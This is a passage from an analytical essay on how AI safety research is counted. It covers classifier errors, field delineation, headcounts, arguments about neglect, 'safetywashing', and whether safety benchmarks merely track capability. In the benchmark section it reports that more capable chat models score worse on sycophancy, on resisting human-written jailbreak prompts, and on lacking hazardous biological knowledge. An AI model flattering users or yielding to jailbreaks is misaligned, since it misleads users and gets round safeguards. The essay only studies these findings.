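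The census uses a similar definition of safety, and its results are close. Between 2020 and 2025, the safety share was 3.1 percent at the ten conferences in *Whose Safety?* and 3.2 percent at the census's three, all of which are among the ten. The seven extra conferences, which include venues on language processing and ethics, probably made little difference to the overall share. The agreement suggests that neither result depends on one team's instructions to one language model. It is weaker evidence that either result is correct, because two models given similar definitions may make similar mistakes.

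### Different comparison sets

Bibliometricians call the problem of deciding which publications belong to a field "field delineation". It affects a safety share twice, since somebody has to delineate AI research as well as safety research. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, tested four ways of finding AI papers among 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards:

- a keyword search of titles and abstracts, with 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones;
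- "fields of study", which compares a publication's text with text about each field from Wikipedia and the academic sources that Wikipedia cites;
- a classifier that they trained on the subject labels of arXiv papers;
- the Map of Science, from which they took every publication in clusters where most papers appeared to be about AI.

They checked the results against 88,305 papers from leading AI conferences and against arXiv's own labels.

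| Method | AI publications found | Recall, conference papers | Precision, arXiv | Recall, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Map of Science | 1.73 million | 76% | 89% | 72% |

Fields of study and the arXiv classifier identified nearly the same number of publications, but only 56 percent of each set also appeared in the other. Five million publications were marked as AI research by at least one of the four methods, but only about 595,000 were marked by all four. Two studies can therefore report the same total even though much of the research they count differs.

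The arXiv classifier had an advantage in these tests because its training data came from arXiv and included many of the conference papers. Some of its apparent misses were also reasonable. One was a study of an anonymous online marketplace, accepted by a web conference, that many people wouldn't call AI research.

Depending on the classification method, authors in China contributed to between 35 and 44 percent of the AI publications, while the American share stayed at 13 or 14 percent. The share of China's AI research that concerns safety could therefore change even if the same papers were counted as safety research.

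Dividing Toner and Acharya's 15,197 safety papers by each total gives a rough idea of how the choice of method affects the overall share. The share is 0.9 percent using the Map of Science, about 0.6 percent using the keyword search, fields of study or the arXiv classifier, and 0.3 percent using the 5 million publications that at least one method marked as AI. All are below 1 percent, but the highest is almost three times the lowest. The lower figures are probably too low, because a wider collection of AI research would also contain more safety papers.

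ETO's safety articles have to pass an AI classifier and then a safety classifier. If the AI classifier finds 81 percent of them, as it did with conference papers, and the safety classifier finds 79.8 percent of those, the combined recall is

$$0.81 \times 0.798 \approx 65\%$$

If the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, the number of safety articles would be much too low. Safety's share of AI articles would be less distorted, because the AI classifier also misses other AI articles, which makes the comparison set smaller too.

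ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* provides a check on that comparison set. It reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine from 2019 to 2024, roughly 10 percent of English-language AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. The 56,000 safety articles implied by ETO's current data are 2.8 percent of that total, close to the earlier estimate of 3 percent. Classifying medical AI as medicine and leaving it out of the total would raise the share to about 3.1 percent if none of the safety articles were medical.

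### Extending a search through citations

In 2006, Michel Zitt and Elise Bassecoulard set the boundaries of nanoscience by starting with a keyword search and adding papers linked to the results by citations. The final set of papers therefore depends on which ones the search finds.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post on LessWrong, describes a similar extension for AI safety. Its author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. The author then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 it confidently classified as safety research. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers.

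The author acknowledges that the collection is biased towards the starting papers and underrepresents work without an arXiv version. After a commenter pointed to interpretability research on two websites, the author found that the collection was missing two papers from Transformer Circuits and everything from Distill.

The three-citation rule probably also distorts the trend. Fewer of the starting papers existed in 2020 than in 2025, when nearly all of them were available to cite, so early papers were less likely to qualify even if they dealt with the same problems. The author suspects that papers from 2020 and 2021 are especially likely to be missing, so a yearly count from this database would exaggerate the field's growth.

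### Moving one cluster

A single borderline decision can also change which topics seem to dominate. Toner and Acharya had doubts about including research on learning from demonstrations, which made up most of cluster #5424. The table shows how leaving out either that cluster or #3735, the large cluster on adversarial examples, affects their three topics.

| Clusters included | Robustness | Interpretability | Reward learning | Total |
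|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 6,154 (40%) | 5,004 (33%) | 4,039 (27%) | 15,197 |
| Without #5424, robots learning from people | 6,154 (48%) | 5,004 (39%) | 1,787 (14%) | 12,945 |
| Without #3735, adversarial examples | 1,748 (16%) | 5,004 (46%) | 4,039 (37%) | 10,791 |

Leaving out #5424 cuts reward learning's share roughly in half and raises robustness from 40 to 48 percent, although nobody has written or withdrawn a robustness paper. Removing a group that makes up a fraction $r$ of the total multiplies the share of every topic outside it by

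$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Cluster #5424 holds 14.8 percent of the papers, so the shares of robustness and interpretability both rise by a factor of 1.17.

The effect is this large because the study classified clusters instead of individual papers. Toner and Acharya estimated that 68 percent of cluster #5424 was relevant to reward learning, and some of its papers dealt with robots collaborating with people instead of copying them. Someone judging each paper separately could have kept some and rejected others, but classifying by cluster meant including or excluding all 2,252.

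Excluding #3735 is also a realistic alternative, because a definition limited to frontier AI would leave out most research on fooling image classifiers. Robustness would then fall from first place to last, and interpretability would become the largest topic, as it is in the 2026 census. The two studies may therefore have different largest topics partly because they treat adversarial examples differently, and not only because researchers' interests have changed.

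### One label or several

When a paper can have several labels, a topic's share can validly be calculated from either the number of papers or the larger number of labels. Stanford HAI counted 641 papers on security and safety in 2025, which was 42 percent of the 1,521 responsible AI papers but 37 percent of the 1,756 topic labels.

Giving each paper one label avoids this ambiguity, but researchers must then choose a label when a paper fits more than one topic. Roytburg and Miller partly avoided this choice by giving 609 papers a mixed label. If those papers counted towards safety, its total would rise by 21 percent. If they also counted towards ethics, the two fields together would have 7,051 entries from 6,442 papers. A reader could then make either field look larger by quoting its total without the other.

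### Small errors in a small field

Safety research is a small part of AI research, so even a low error rate can have a large effect on the count. Suppose that safety papers make up a fraction $\pi$ of a corpus. A classifier has recall $R$ and wrongly marks a fraction $f$ of all the other papers, which is its false positive rate. The share that it reports, $q$, is

$$q = R\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

The first part of the sum is the safety papers that the classifier finds, and the second is the other papers that it marks by mistake. Its precision is therefore

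$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that 2 percent of papers are about safety, and that a classifier has 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. In a corpus of 100,000 papers, it finds 1,600 of the 2,000 safety papers and wrongly marks 980 of the other 98,000. Its total is 2,580 papers, or 2.6 percent of the corpus. It labels 98.6 percent of all papers correctly, but its precision is only 62 percent, which means that nearly two in five of the papers it counts are not about safety.

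The same classifier performs much worse on rarer topics:

| True share | Reported share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 90% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 7% |

As a topic becomes rarer, there are fewer papers on it, but the number of other papers that the classifier can wrongly mark hardly changes. The reported share therefore approaches the false positive rate instead of zero. In the last row, the reported share is almost eleven times the true share.

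If $R$ and $f$ are known, one can work backwards from the reported share. Expanding the first equation gives $q = f + \pi(R-f)$, and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{R-f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, the correction gives (0.0258 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 2 percent.

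For a small field, the correction depends heavily on the false positive rate, $f$. With a reported share of 2.58 percent, raising $f$ from 0.5 to 1.5 percent lowers the estimate from 2.6 to 1.4 percent. Raising recall from 70 to 90 percent lowers it only from 2.3 to 1.8 percent. But a small test can't measure $f$ precisely. Among 300 papers that aren't about safety, a classifier would make one or two mistakes on average if $f$ were 0.5 percent, and four or five if it were 1.5 percent. Chance variation could easily hide that difference. Measuring a rate of 1 percent to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 labelled papers.

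The test papers also have to resemble the corpus. ETO's classifier had a false positive rate of about 13 percent on its validation set. Using that rate to correct a reported share of 3 percent gives a true share of minus 15 percent, which is impossible, so the rate doesn't apply to AI research in general.

The estimated true share depends heavily on the false positive rate. With ETO's recall of 79.8 percent, the true share would be 3.5 percent if the classifier wrongly marked 0.2 percent of other articles, 2.5 percent if it wrongly marked 1 percent, and 1.3 percent if it wrongly marked 2 percent.

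Classification errors matter even more when a study divides safety research into smaller topics. The 2026 census has nine papers on control. If its language model wrongly assigned 1 percent of the other 2,319 safety papers to control, the topic would gain 23 papers and appear more than three times as large. If the model missed five control papers, including them would raise the count by over half.

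### Growth or relabelling

A constant false positive rate tends to understate growth. If the true share rose from 0.3 to 8 percent, the share measured by the classifier in the example would rise from 1.2 to 7.3 percent, about sixfold instead of 27-fold. Changes in vocabulary can exaggerate growth.

Suppose that researchers publish $N$ papers on a problem in one year and that a study marks a fraction $p$ of them as safety research. The number of marked papers is $Np$, so its growth between two years is

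$$\frac{N_2p_2}{N_1p_1} = \frac{N_2}{N_1} \times \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

The number of papers a keyword search finds can grow because there is more research on the problem or because more of the papers use the keywords. In CSET's main cluster on adversarial attacks, the share of papers that used terms such as "safety" and "robustness" rose from 25 to 57 percent. A search for those terms would have found 2.3 times as many papers even if the cluster had not grown.

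Schoeberl and colleagues warn that the terms most associated with AI research in 2022 differ from those of 2012. ETO's *New features* calls keyword searches "brittle" for the same reason. A classifier is easier to update, but updating it can change its definition of AI. Schoeberl and colleagues trained a newer version of their arXiv model after the number of papers with AI labels had grown by 130 percent. A model trained on those labels learns what authors and arXiv's editors currently call AI. If a study applies a new model only to new papers, readers can mistake the effect of the new model for a change in research.

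The census used one model and one definition for all its years, but the definition is tied to frontier AI, which probably explains why it found only nine safety papers in 2019. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on a few classification decisions about that year. If the 2026 count stayed the same, 36 more papers in 2019 would have reduced the 25-fold growth to fivefold, and 104 more to twofold. A broader definition would also add papers in 2026, so these figures are not estimates of growth under such a definition.

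In ETO's current data, which use a broader definition, the combined count of safety articles from the ten leading countries rose about 2.6-fold between 2019 and 2024. This is a rough estimate that assumes output grew at a steady rate in each country. Over the same period, the census's safety papers rose 41-fold, from 9 to 370, while all papers at its conferences rose 3.3-fold. ETO's classifier may have missed some recent work on chatbots, but it would have to have missed a great deal to explain the whole difference.

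Much of the census's growth could still be real under its own definition of AI safety. Researchers could hardly study deception by frontier chatbots in 2019, and some people now working on it may not have been interested in safety before. It is unclear how much of the increase came from robustness researchers who switched to language models.

Several tests could help to separate these possibilities:

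- Researchers could take abstracts from 2019 about attacks on image classifiers, rewrite them to describe attacks on chatbots, and classify them again. If many moved into the safety class, the definition would be responding to the type of system more than to the problem.
- They could look up what the authors of safety papers in 2026 had published in 2019. Former robustness researchers would suggest a change of subject, while people from unrelated fields would suggest that safety research had attracted new workers.
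- People could judge papers from every year with the dates and the names of AI systems removed. If the rise became much smaller, some of the original growth probably came from clues about the period.
- Someone could count all papers that cite a fixed set of founding works, whatever words they use. This would track existing research communities through changes in vocabulary, though it would miss new topics that don't cite those works.

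A robustness researcher who starts studying chatbots adds to what is known about frontier AI, even if the number of people working on safety stays the same. Someone interested in the reliability of chatbots would count this as growth, but someone estimating how many new researchers have joined the field would not.

### Checks that make a count credible

The studies differ in how much they let readers check:

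| Study | Comparison with human judgements | Agreement between people | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2,806 labelled articles, with precision and recall | 75% of 256 articles | Labels for OpenAlex, but not the full corpus |
| Roytburg and Miller | Tests on 225 and 120 papers | 93% of 120 papers | Promised on acceptance |
| Toner and Acharya | A random sample from each shortlisted cluster | None given | Map of Science, though the old clusters are gone |
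| The 2026 census | None in its announcement | None in its announcement | Paper labels, instructions and code |

A good labelled sample includes both marked and unmarked papers, because marked papers alone can't show how many the method missed. In 2026, the census left 10,980 papers outside its safety class. If people read a random 1,000 of them and found five that belonged in the safety class, the best estimate would be 55 missed papers. The true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 130, but even that range would show whether the total of 999 was roughly right.

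Studies should also say how often two people agree and how often they would agree by chance. If two people each labelled 2 percent of papers as safety research at random, they would agree on 96 percent of papers, nearly always that a paper was not about safety. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. ETO's two groups agreed on 75 percent of articles. An estimated 31 percent or so of the validation set was safety research. If each group marked that share as safety research, chance agreement would be 57 percent and kappa would be about 0.42, which is only moderate agreement.

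The Emerging Technology Overlay and the census both have open data, so outsiders can check individual labels without repeating either study. The census also publishes its instructions, so another team could change one sentence of the definition, run the classification again and see which papers' labels changed.

Publishing the total under more than one definition would be especially useful, and it should take little extra work for two of the studies. The census and *Whose Safety?* both put every paper into one of four classes, so their teams could add the reliability and ethics classes to the safety class and get a total much closer to the one under ETO's broad definition. Plotting the narrow and broad totals for each year would show how much of the growth since 2019 depends on counting only work on the most capable systems.

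## What the counts are used to argue

People usually cite counts of safety papers to argue that AI research neglects safety. Some researchers instead use them to argue that the label "AI safety" should cover much more than the risk of human extinction. The counts alone are not enough to establish either conclusion.

### The argument from a small share

The best-known version of the neglect argument appeared in *Science* in May 2024, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that only "an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety". They cited Toner and Acharya's brief and ETO's Almanac as it stood in February 2024. The range seems to be their own, since the brief estimated less than 1 percent and ETO 2 percent.

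Ashwin Acharya co-wrote both the brief and the *Science* paper, and both estimates came from CSET, so the paper doesn't independently confirm them. Semafor reported that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose backer, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, strongly supports work on AI safety. But ETO's broad definition raises safety's share and makes the field look less neglected, so the low figure is unlikely to come from a wish to exaggerate the neglect.

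Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Between 1 and 3 percent of AI publications are about safety.
2. Publications show roughly how researchers divide their effort.
3. Advanced AI could cause enormous harm, and making systems more capable won't remove the danger by itself.
4. Preventing that harm needs a much larger share of the effort.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

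The argument hardly depends on an exact count. If ETO's classifier had missed half of all safety articles, the share would still be only about 4 to 6 percent. Even the 8.3 percent that the 2026 census found at leading conferences is a quarter of what Bengio and colleagues ask for. The argument's premises about effort and about how much would be enough are much easier to dispute.

### From papers to effort

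Suppose that safety research receives a fraction $s$ of all effort, and that a year of other AI research produces $r$ times as many papers as a year of safety research. If safety papers make up a fraction $q$ of all papers, then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = r \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If $q$ is 2 percent, safety's share of effort is 1 percent if safety researchers publish twice as many papers per unit of effort as other researchers ($r = 0.5$), and about 4 percent if they publish half as many ($r = 2$). Safety would already receive a third of all effort only if other researchers published about 25 times as many papers per unit of effort as safety researchers. With the census's 8.3 percent as $q$, the figure is between five and six times as many.

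Company secrecy could raise or lower $r$. Companies leave some safety research unpublished, but Semafor observed that the big ones now keep most of their other breakthroughs private too. A company that publishes its safety work to improve its reputation and hides its best training methods will look more devoted to safety than it is.

Paper counts are an even worse measure of spending, which is what Bengio and colleagues want to redirect. They cite a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to make. In a paper count, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 has the same weight as a student's paper that cost a few thousand dollars. If capability research uses more computing power per paper, safety's share of spending is lower than its share of papers.

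Safety's share also depends on which papers it is compared with. Bengio and colleagues contrast safety with making AI systems more powerful, but most AI publications are about neither. A paper that uses an existing neural network to read chest X-rays counts toward the total without advancing AI. Safety's share would be larger if the comparison included only research that makes general-purpose systems more capable, but nobody has published that count.

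### Counting people instead

Headcounts measure effort more directly than publication counts do. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time equivalent. His totals were about 600 for technical research and 500 for other work, such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

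These small numbers cover only people at organisations that McAleese recognised as working on safety. He found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group on the list, objected that many academics work on safety without using the label. He also put his centre's staff at 18 full-time equivalents, compared with McAleese's 10. Another commenter thought that only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for his institute worked on the governance of very advanced AI, so the counts are too high in some places and too low in others.

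The headcount of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the census count of safety papers at the three conferences rose more than 15-fold, from 48 to 744. If the listed staff had written all of these papers, their output per person would have grown nearly eightfold. More likely, people outside these organisations wrote most of the new papers, or the census's definition came to fit more of what researchers already did. A low headcount therefore shows that few researchers work at organisations dedicated to safety, but it can't confirm that few work on safety topics.

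### Relevant work by people with other aims

Gavin Leech argued the opposite in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that people who counted only dedicated safety groups had ignored useful work by ordinary academics. Some capability research also makes present systems safer, and some research on present systems will help with much more advanced ones. Because academia is so large, even a small overlap with safety research could amount to a lot of work.

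Let $C$ be the share of AI research that is about capabilities and $S$ the share about the safety of present systems. If a fraction $a$ of capability research also helps with present safety, and a fraction $b$ of work on present safety also helps with advanced AI, the relevant share of all AI research is

$$R = (C \times a + S) \times b$$

Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. With 90,000 researchers and the invented values $C$ = 90 percent, $S$ = 5 percent, $a$ = 5 percent and $b$ = 10 percent, $R$ is 0.95 percent, or 855 people. Leech assumed that such work was 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, so the 855 would be equivalent to 171 dedicated researchers. One of his lists of the dedicated field had about 110 people, which would make the two contributions similar in size.

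The result depends almost entirely on the discount. One commenter could imagine a discount of only 10 percent for researchers who aren't aiming at the problem, but would not have been surprised by 98 percent, which would reduce the 171 to 17. Another commenter guessed that dedicated groups did about 70 percent of the valuable work, which in this example implies a discount of nearly 95 percent. He also noticed that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, then named two from dedicated groups in 2019 alone that Leech considered more significant.

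Others questioned whether the overlap makes safety a lower priority. They argued that every cause benefits from research done for other reasons, so safety becomes a lower priority only if it benefits more than other causes do. The fact that thousands of biologists study animals, for example, doesn't show that animal welfare gets enough attention. Another reply was that some kinds of safety research can't substitute for others. If preventing a disaster requires progress on both robustness and alignment, even a large number of robustness papers won't make up for a lack of alignment research.

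Leech thought safety should probably remain just as high a priority, because even the larger field was extremely small next to investment in capabilities. He had low confidence in his specific estimates, but his model is a useful corrective to counts that give every paper either full weight or none. Someone worried about advanced AI might give most of ETO's articles a weight close to zero, which would make the *Science* figure too high for them.

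### How much would be enough

Bengio and colleagues do not derive their target of one third for safety research from publication data, and nobody could derive it from counts alone. A field can be small because its problems are easy, or because money would not help. Semafor mentioned the writer Tamlyn Hunt's view that nobody can make superintelligent AI reliably safe and that the only answer is to pause development. If he is right, a larger share for safety research would be largely wasted.

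Semafor also suggested that 30,000 safety papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety came before the Model T. But that total may still be too low if AI could do far more damage than cars. Semafor concluded that officials who care about safety would achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI law. People can therefore use the same 2 percent figure to argue for quite different policies.

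A funder needs to know how much good an extra researcher would do, which depends on the size of the danger, the difficulty of the problems and the supply of capable people. The *Science* paper's case for reorientation rests mainly on its claims about danger, including the possible loss of human control over AI. The publication count supports the case less, by showing that safety is very unlikely to be receiving a third of the effort already.

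### Ranking countries

Semafor reported that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1 percent of Chinese ones. The comparison uses ETO's figures, which leave out articles published solely in Chinese, so the gap may not mean that Chinese researchers care less about safety.

If the 1 percent describes only articles with English titles and abstracts, and Chinese researchers published an equal number in Chinese, safety would have to make up 9 percent of the Chinese-language articles to bring the national share up to 5 percent. Missing articles could narrow the gap, but they are unlikely to close it unless Chinese researchers publish their safety work mainly in Chinese. The comparison would be much more misleading if the Chinese total included Chinese-language AI articles while the safety count excluded them. Semafor doesn't give the Chinese total, so readers can't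 check whether it did.

Rankings by number of articles are less certain. In ETO's current data, American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles and Chinese authors to roughly 6,700. About 5,100 additional safety articles published only in Chinese would reverse the order, but nobody has counted the Chinese-only articles by ETO's definition.

Such rankings show who is visible in English-language research, which helps people find collaborators or choose universities to visit. They don't measure how seriously a government takes AI risk or what companies do in private. A country can also have a low safety share because it publishes many AI papers on other topics, such as using AI in factories.

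The headcount has the same problem, more severely. McAleese's technical list includes only one group at a Chinese university, with 10 full-time equivalents, or less than 2 percent of the total, while Chinese authors contributed to 12 percent of ETO's safety articles. A commenter pointed out that several Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly call their work AI safety.

### The argument for a wider label

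Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use the 383 papers they reviewed to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They argue that peer-reviewed safety research covers many ordinary failures, such as systems that can't handle noisy data or that break constraints while learning. They add that these concerns resemble those in older fields of safety engineering, including aviation and nuclear power.

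They recommend a "pluralistic" conception of AI safety, which also depends on claims about the effects of a narrow one. They argue that tying the label to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions, lead the public to think that safety matters only in extreme scenarios, and turn people who doubt those scenarios against safety measures in general. They do not want researchers to stop studying existential risk.

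If the descriptive premise is only that a substantial literature on ordinary failures exists, a few hundred papers are enough to establish it, whatever biases the search had. In a later article, Kasirzadeh makes the stronger claim that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. That proportion depends on the search, which favoured robustness and left out the forums where people discuss extinction most.

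Even accurate proportions would not show what people mean by "AI safety". A paper on noisy data could match the search through the word "robust" alone, and its authors may never have used the label. Similarly, a search for "crime", "court" and "contract" would find plenty of legal scholarship without showing what politicians mean by "law and order". The reviewers required papers to state a need for safe AI, but they decided for themselves which papers did so.

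A study of meaning would start from texts that contain the phrase and record which harms their authors have in mind. It could reasonably begin with the 608 documents that Azmi and colleagues collected, plus forum posts and company documents. In related work, *Whose Safety?* found that only three of 254 conference papers focused on race described racial harm in safety terms. Researchers who study at least one kind of ordinary harm therefore seem to avoid safety vocabulary almost entirely.

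The same study reports that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none made it central. This is weaker evidence because the study's definitions put any paper mainly about racial discrimination into a separate ethics class. The study defends using this narrow definition because it now governs policy, but objects to the definition itself, arguing that it treats some people's suffering as catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. Like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, the study opposes separating safety from present harms, but it starts from the claim that safety research is narrow, while they start from the claim that it is already broad.

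Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI. They argue that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often think and talk. If they are right, a wide definition would change current usage instead of describing it. The change might still be good, but its supporters would have to defend it by its effects.

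Kasirzadeh does this in her article, arguing that lawmakers could write rules about failures they can observe without settling disputes about superintelligence, and that experts in security, ethics and engineering could work together more easily. She proposes a confidential system for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation's database of near misses. These reasons are sensible, but none depends on how many papers deal with noise and outliers.

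She also answers two objections. The first is that present-day fixes won't work for superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, as when early aircraft inspections grew into strict airworthiness rules. But aircraft engineers could learn from crashes, whereas people worried about extinction expect no second attempt. The second objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money. She replies that this focus does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust, and that visible benefits now could help sustain work on long-term risks. Researchers could test that with surveys and funding records, but not with publication counts.

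Adopting a wider label would also change the neglect argument, because the safety share would rise even if researchers did nothing different. In the 2026 census, the topics most clearly about catastrophe make up 0.2 percent of accepted papers, while the whole safety class makes up 4.2 percent. Someone who favours a wide label needs a separate count to judge whether research on catastrophe is neglected.

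### When the label brings rewards

When funders or employers reward the AI safety label, researchers have a reason to use it. For example, if a funder announces grants for safe AI, a team working on noisy medical images can add a sentence about safety to its next abstract without changing its experiments. A classifier that uses abstracts may then count the paper, and the funder can present the rising count as a success. If conference reviewers disliked the label, researchers would have a reason to avoid it, and the count would fall.

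*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, and describes three ways it can happen. People may treat research as relevant to safety because it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. Companies may report flattering results to look responsible, especially under public pressure. Researchers may describe their work as safety research to win grants. The paper doesn't measure how often any of this occurs, but all three would raise a count that relies on abstracts, affiliations or funders.

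A spending target could produce the same effect on a larger scale. A company that spends 5 percent of its research budget on safety and 30 percent on training chatbots to follow instructions could call the training "alignment", report 35 percent, and meet the target in *Science* without reassigning any employees. Enforcing such a target would require a definition that companies could not broaden, and past attempts to count this field suggest that one would be hard to write.

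### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure something different from general ability. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that varies most between models. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as a single capability score.

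Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking using Spearman's correlation. It is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical and minus 100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. They defined all safety scores so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
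|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
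| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the top four safety benchmarks in the table behaved much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half of the safety benchmarks they studied. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model. The bottom rows show the opposite pattern. More capable models flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

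The choice of metric can create the correlation. A perfectly calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 percent. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term, which is $p(1-p)$ for a model that is right with probability $p$ on every question. Two perfectly calibrated models that are right 90 percent and 60 percent of the time therefore have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores better even though both are equally well calibrated. Among the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1 percent correlation.

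These findings matter for counts because any classifier will probably label a paper that improves a model's TruthfulQA score as safety research. But half of the benchmarks don't necessarily account for half of the papers, and the study left out interpretability, the largest topic in the 2026 census, because it had no well-established benchmarks. A correlation across models also doesn't mean that a particular method works by raising capability. Researchers who apply two methods to the same model can still learn which one makes it better calibrated, even with the Brier score. And a property that improves with capability can still matter for safety. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers may do more good by working on problems that larger models won't solve anyway.

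*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks assess the potential to cause harm, so a more capable model may deserve a worse score because it can help design a weapon. On this view, a strong negative correlation between safety scores and capability can be a sign that a benchmark is working as intended.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. One, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe. Models' official R-Judge scores had a 76 percent correlation with their scores on a standard knowledge test, but the fraction of harmless records they correctly accepted had a correlation of only 16 percent with those scores. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models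 on the official score.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. The model that scored best at refusing harmful tasks was the worst at recognising harmless records. When the researchers had tested only seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between these two abilities, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they tested all 18. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 chat models, which is still small for detecting weaker correlations.

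*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar lack of agreement across 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label tended to rank models alike, but safety benchmarks labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often did not, and some pairs were negatively correlated. The study doesn't treat this as proof of bad design, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently. Two papers can therefore both report progress on "bias" while measuring different things.
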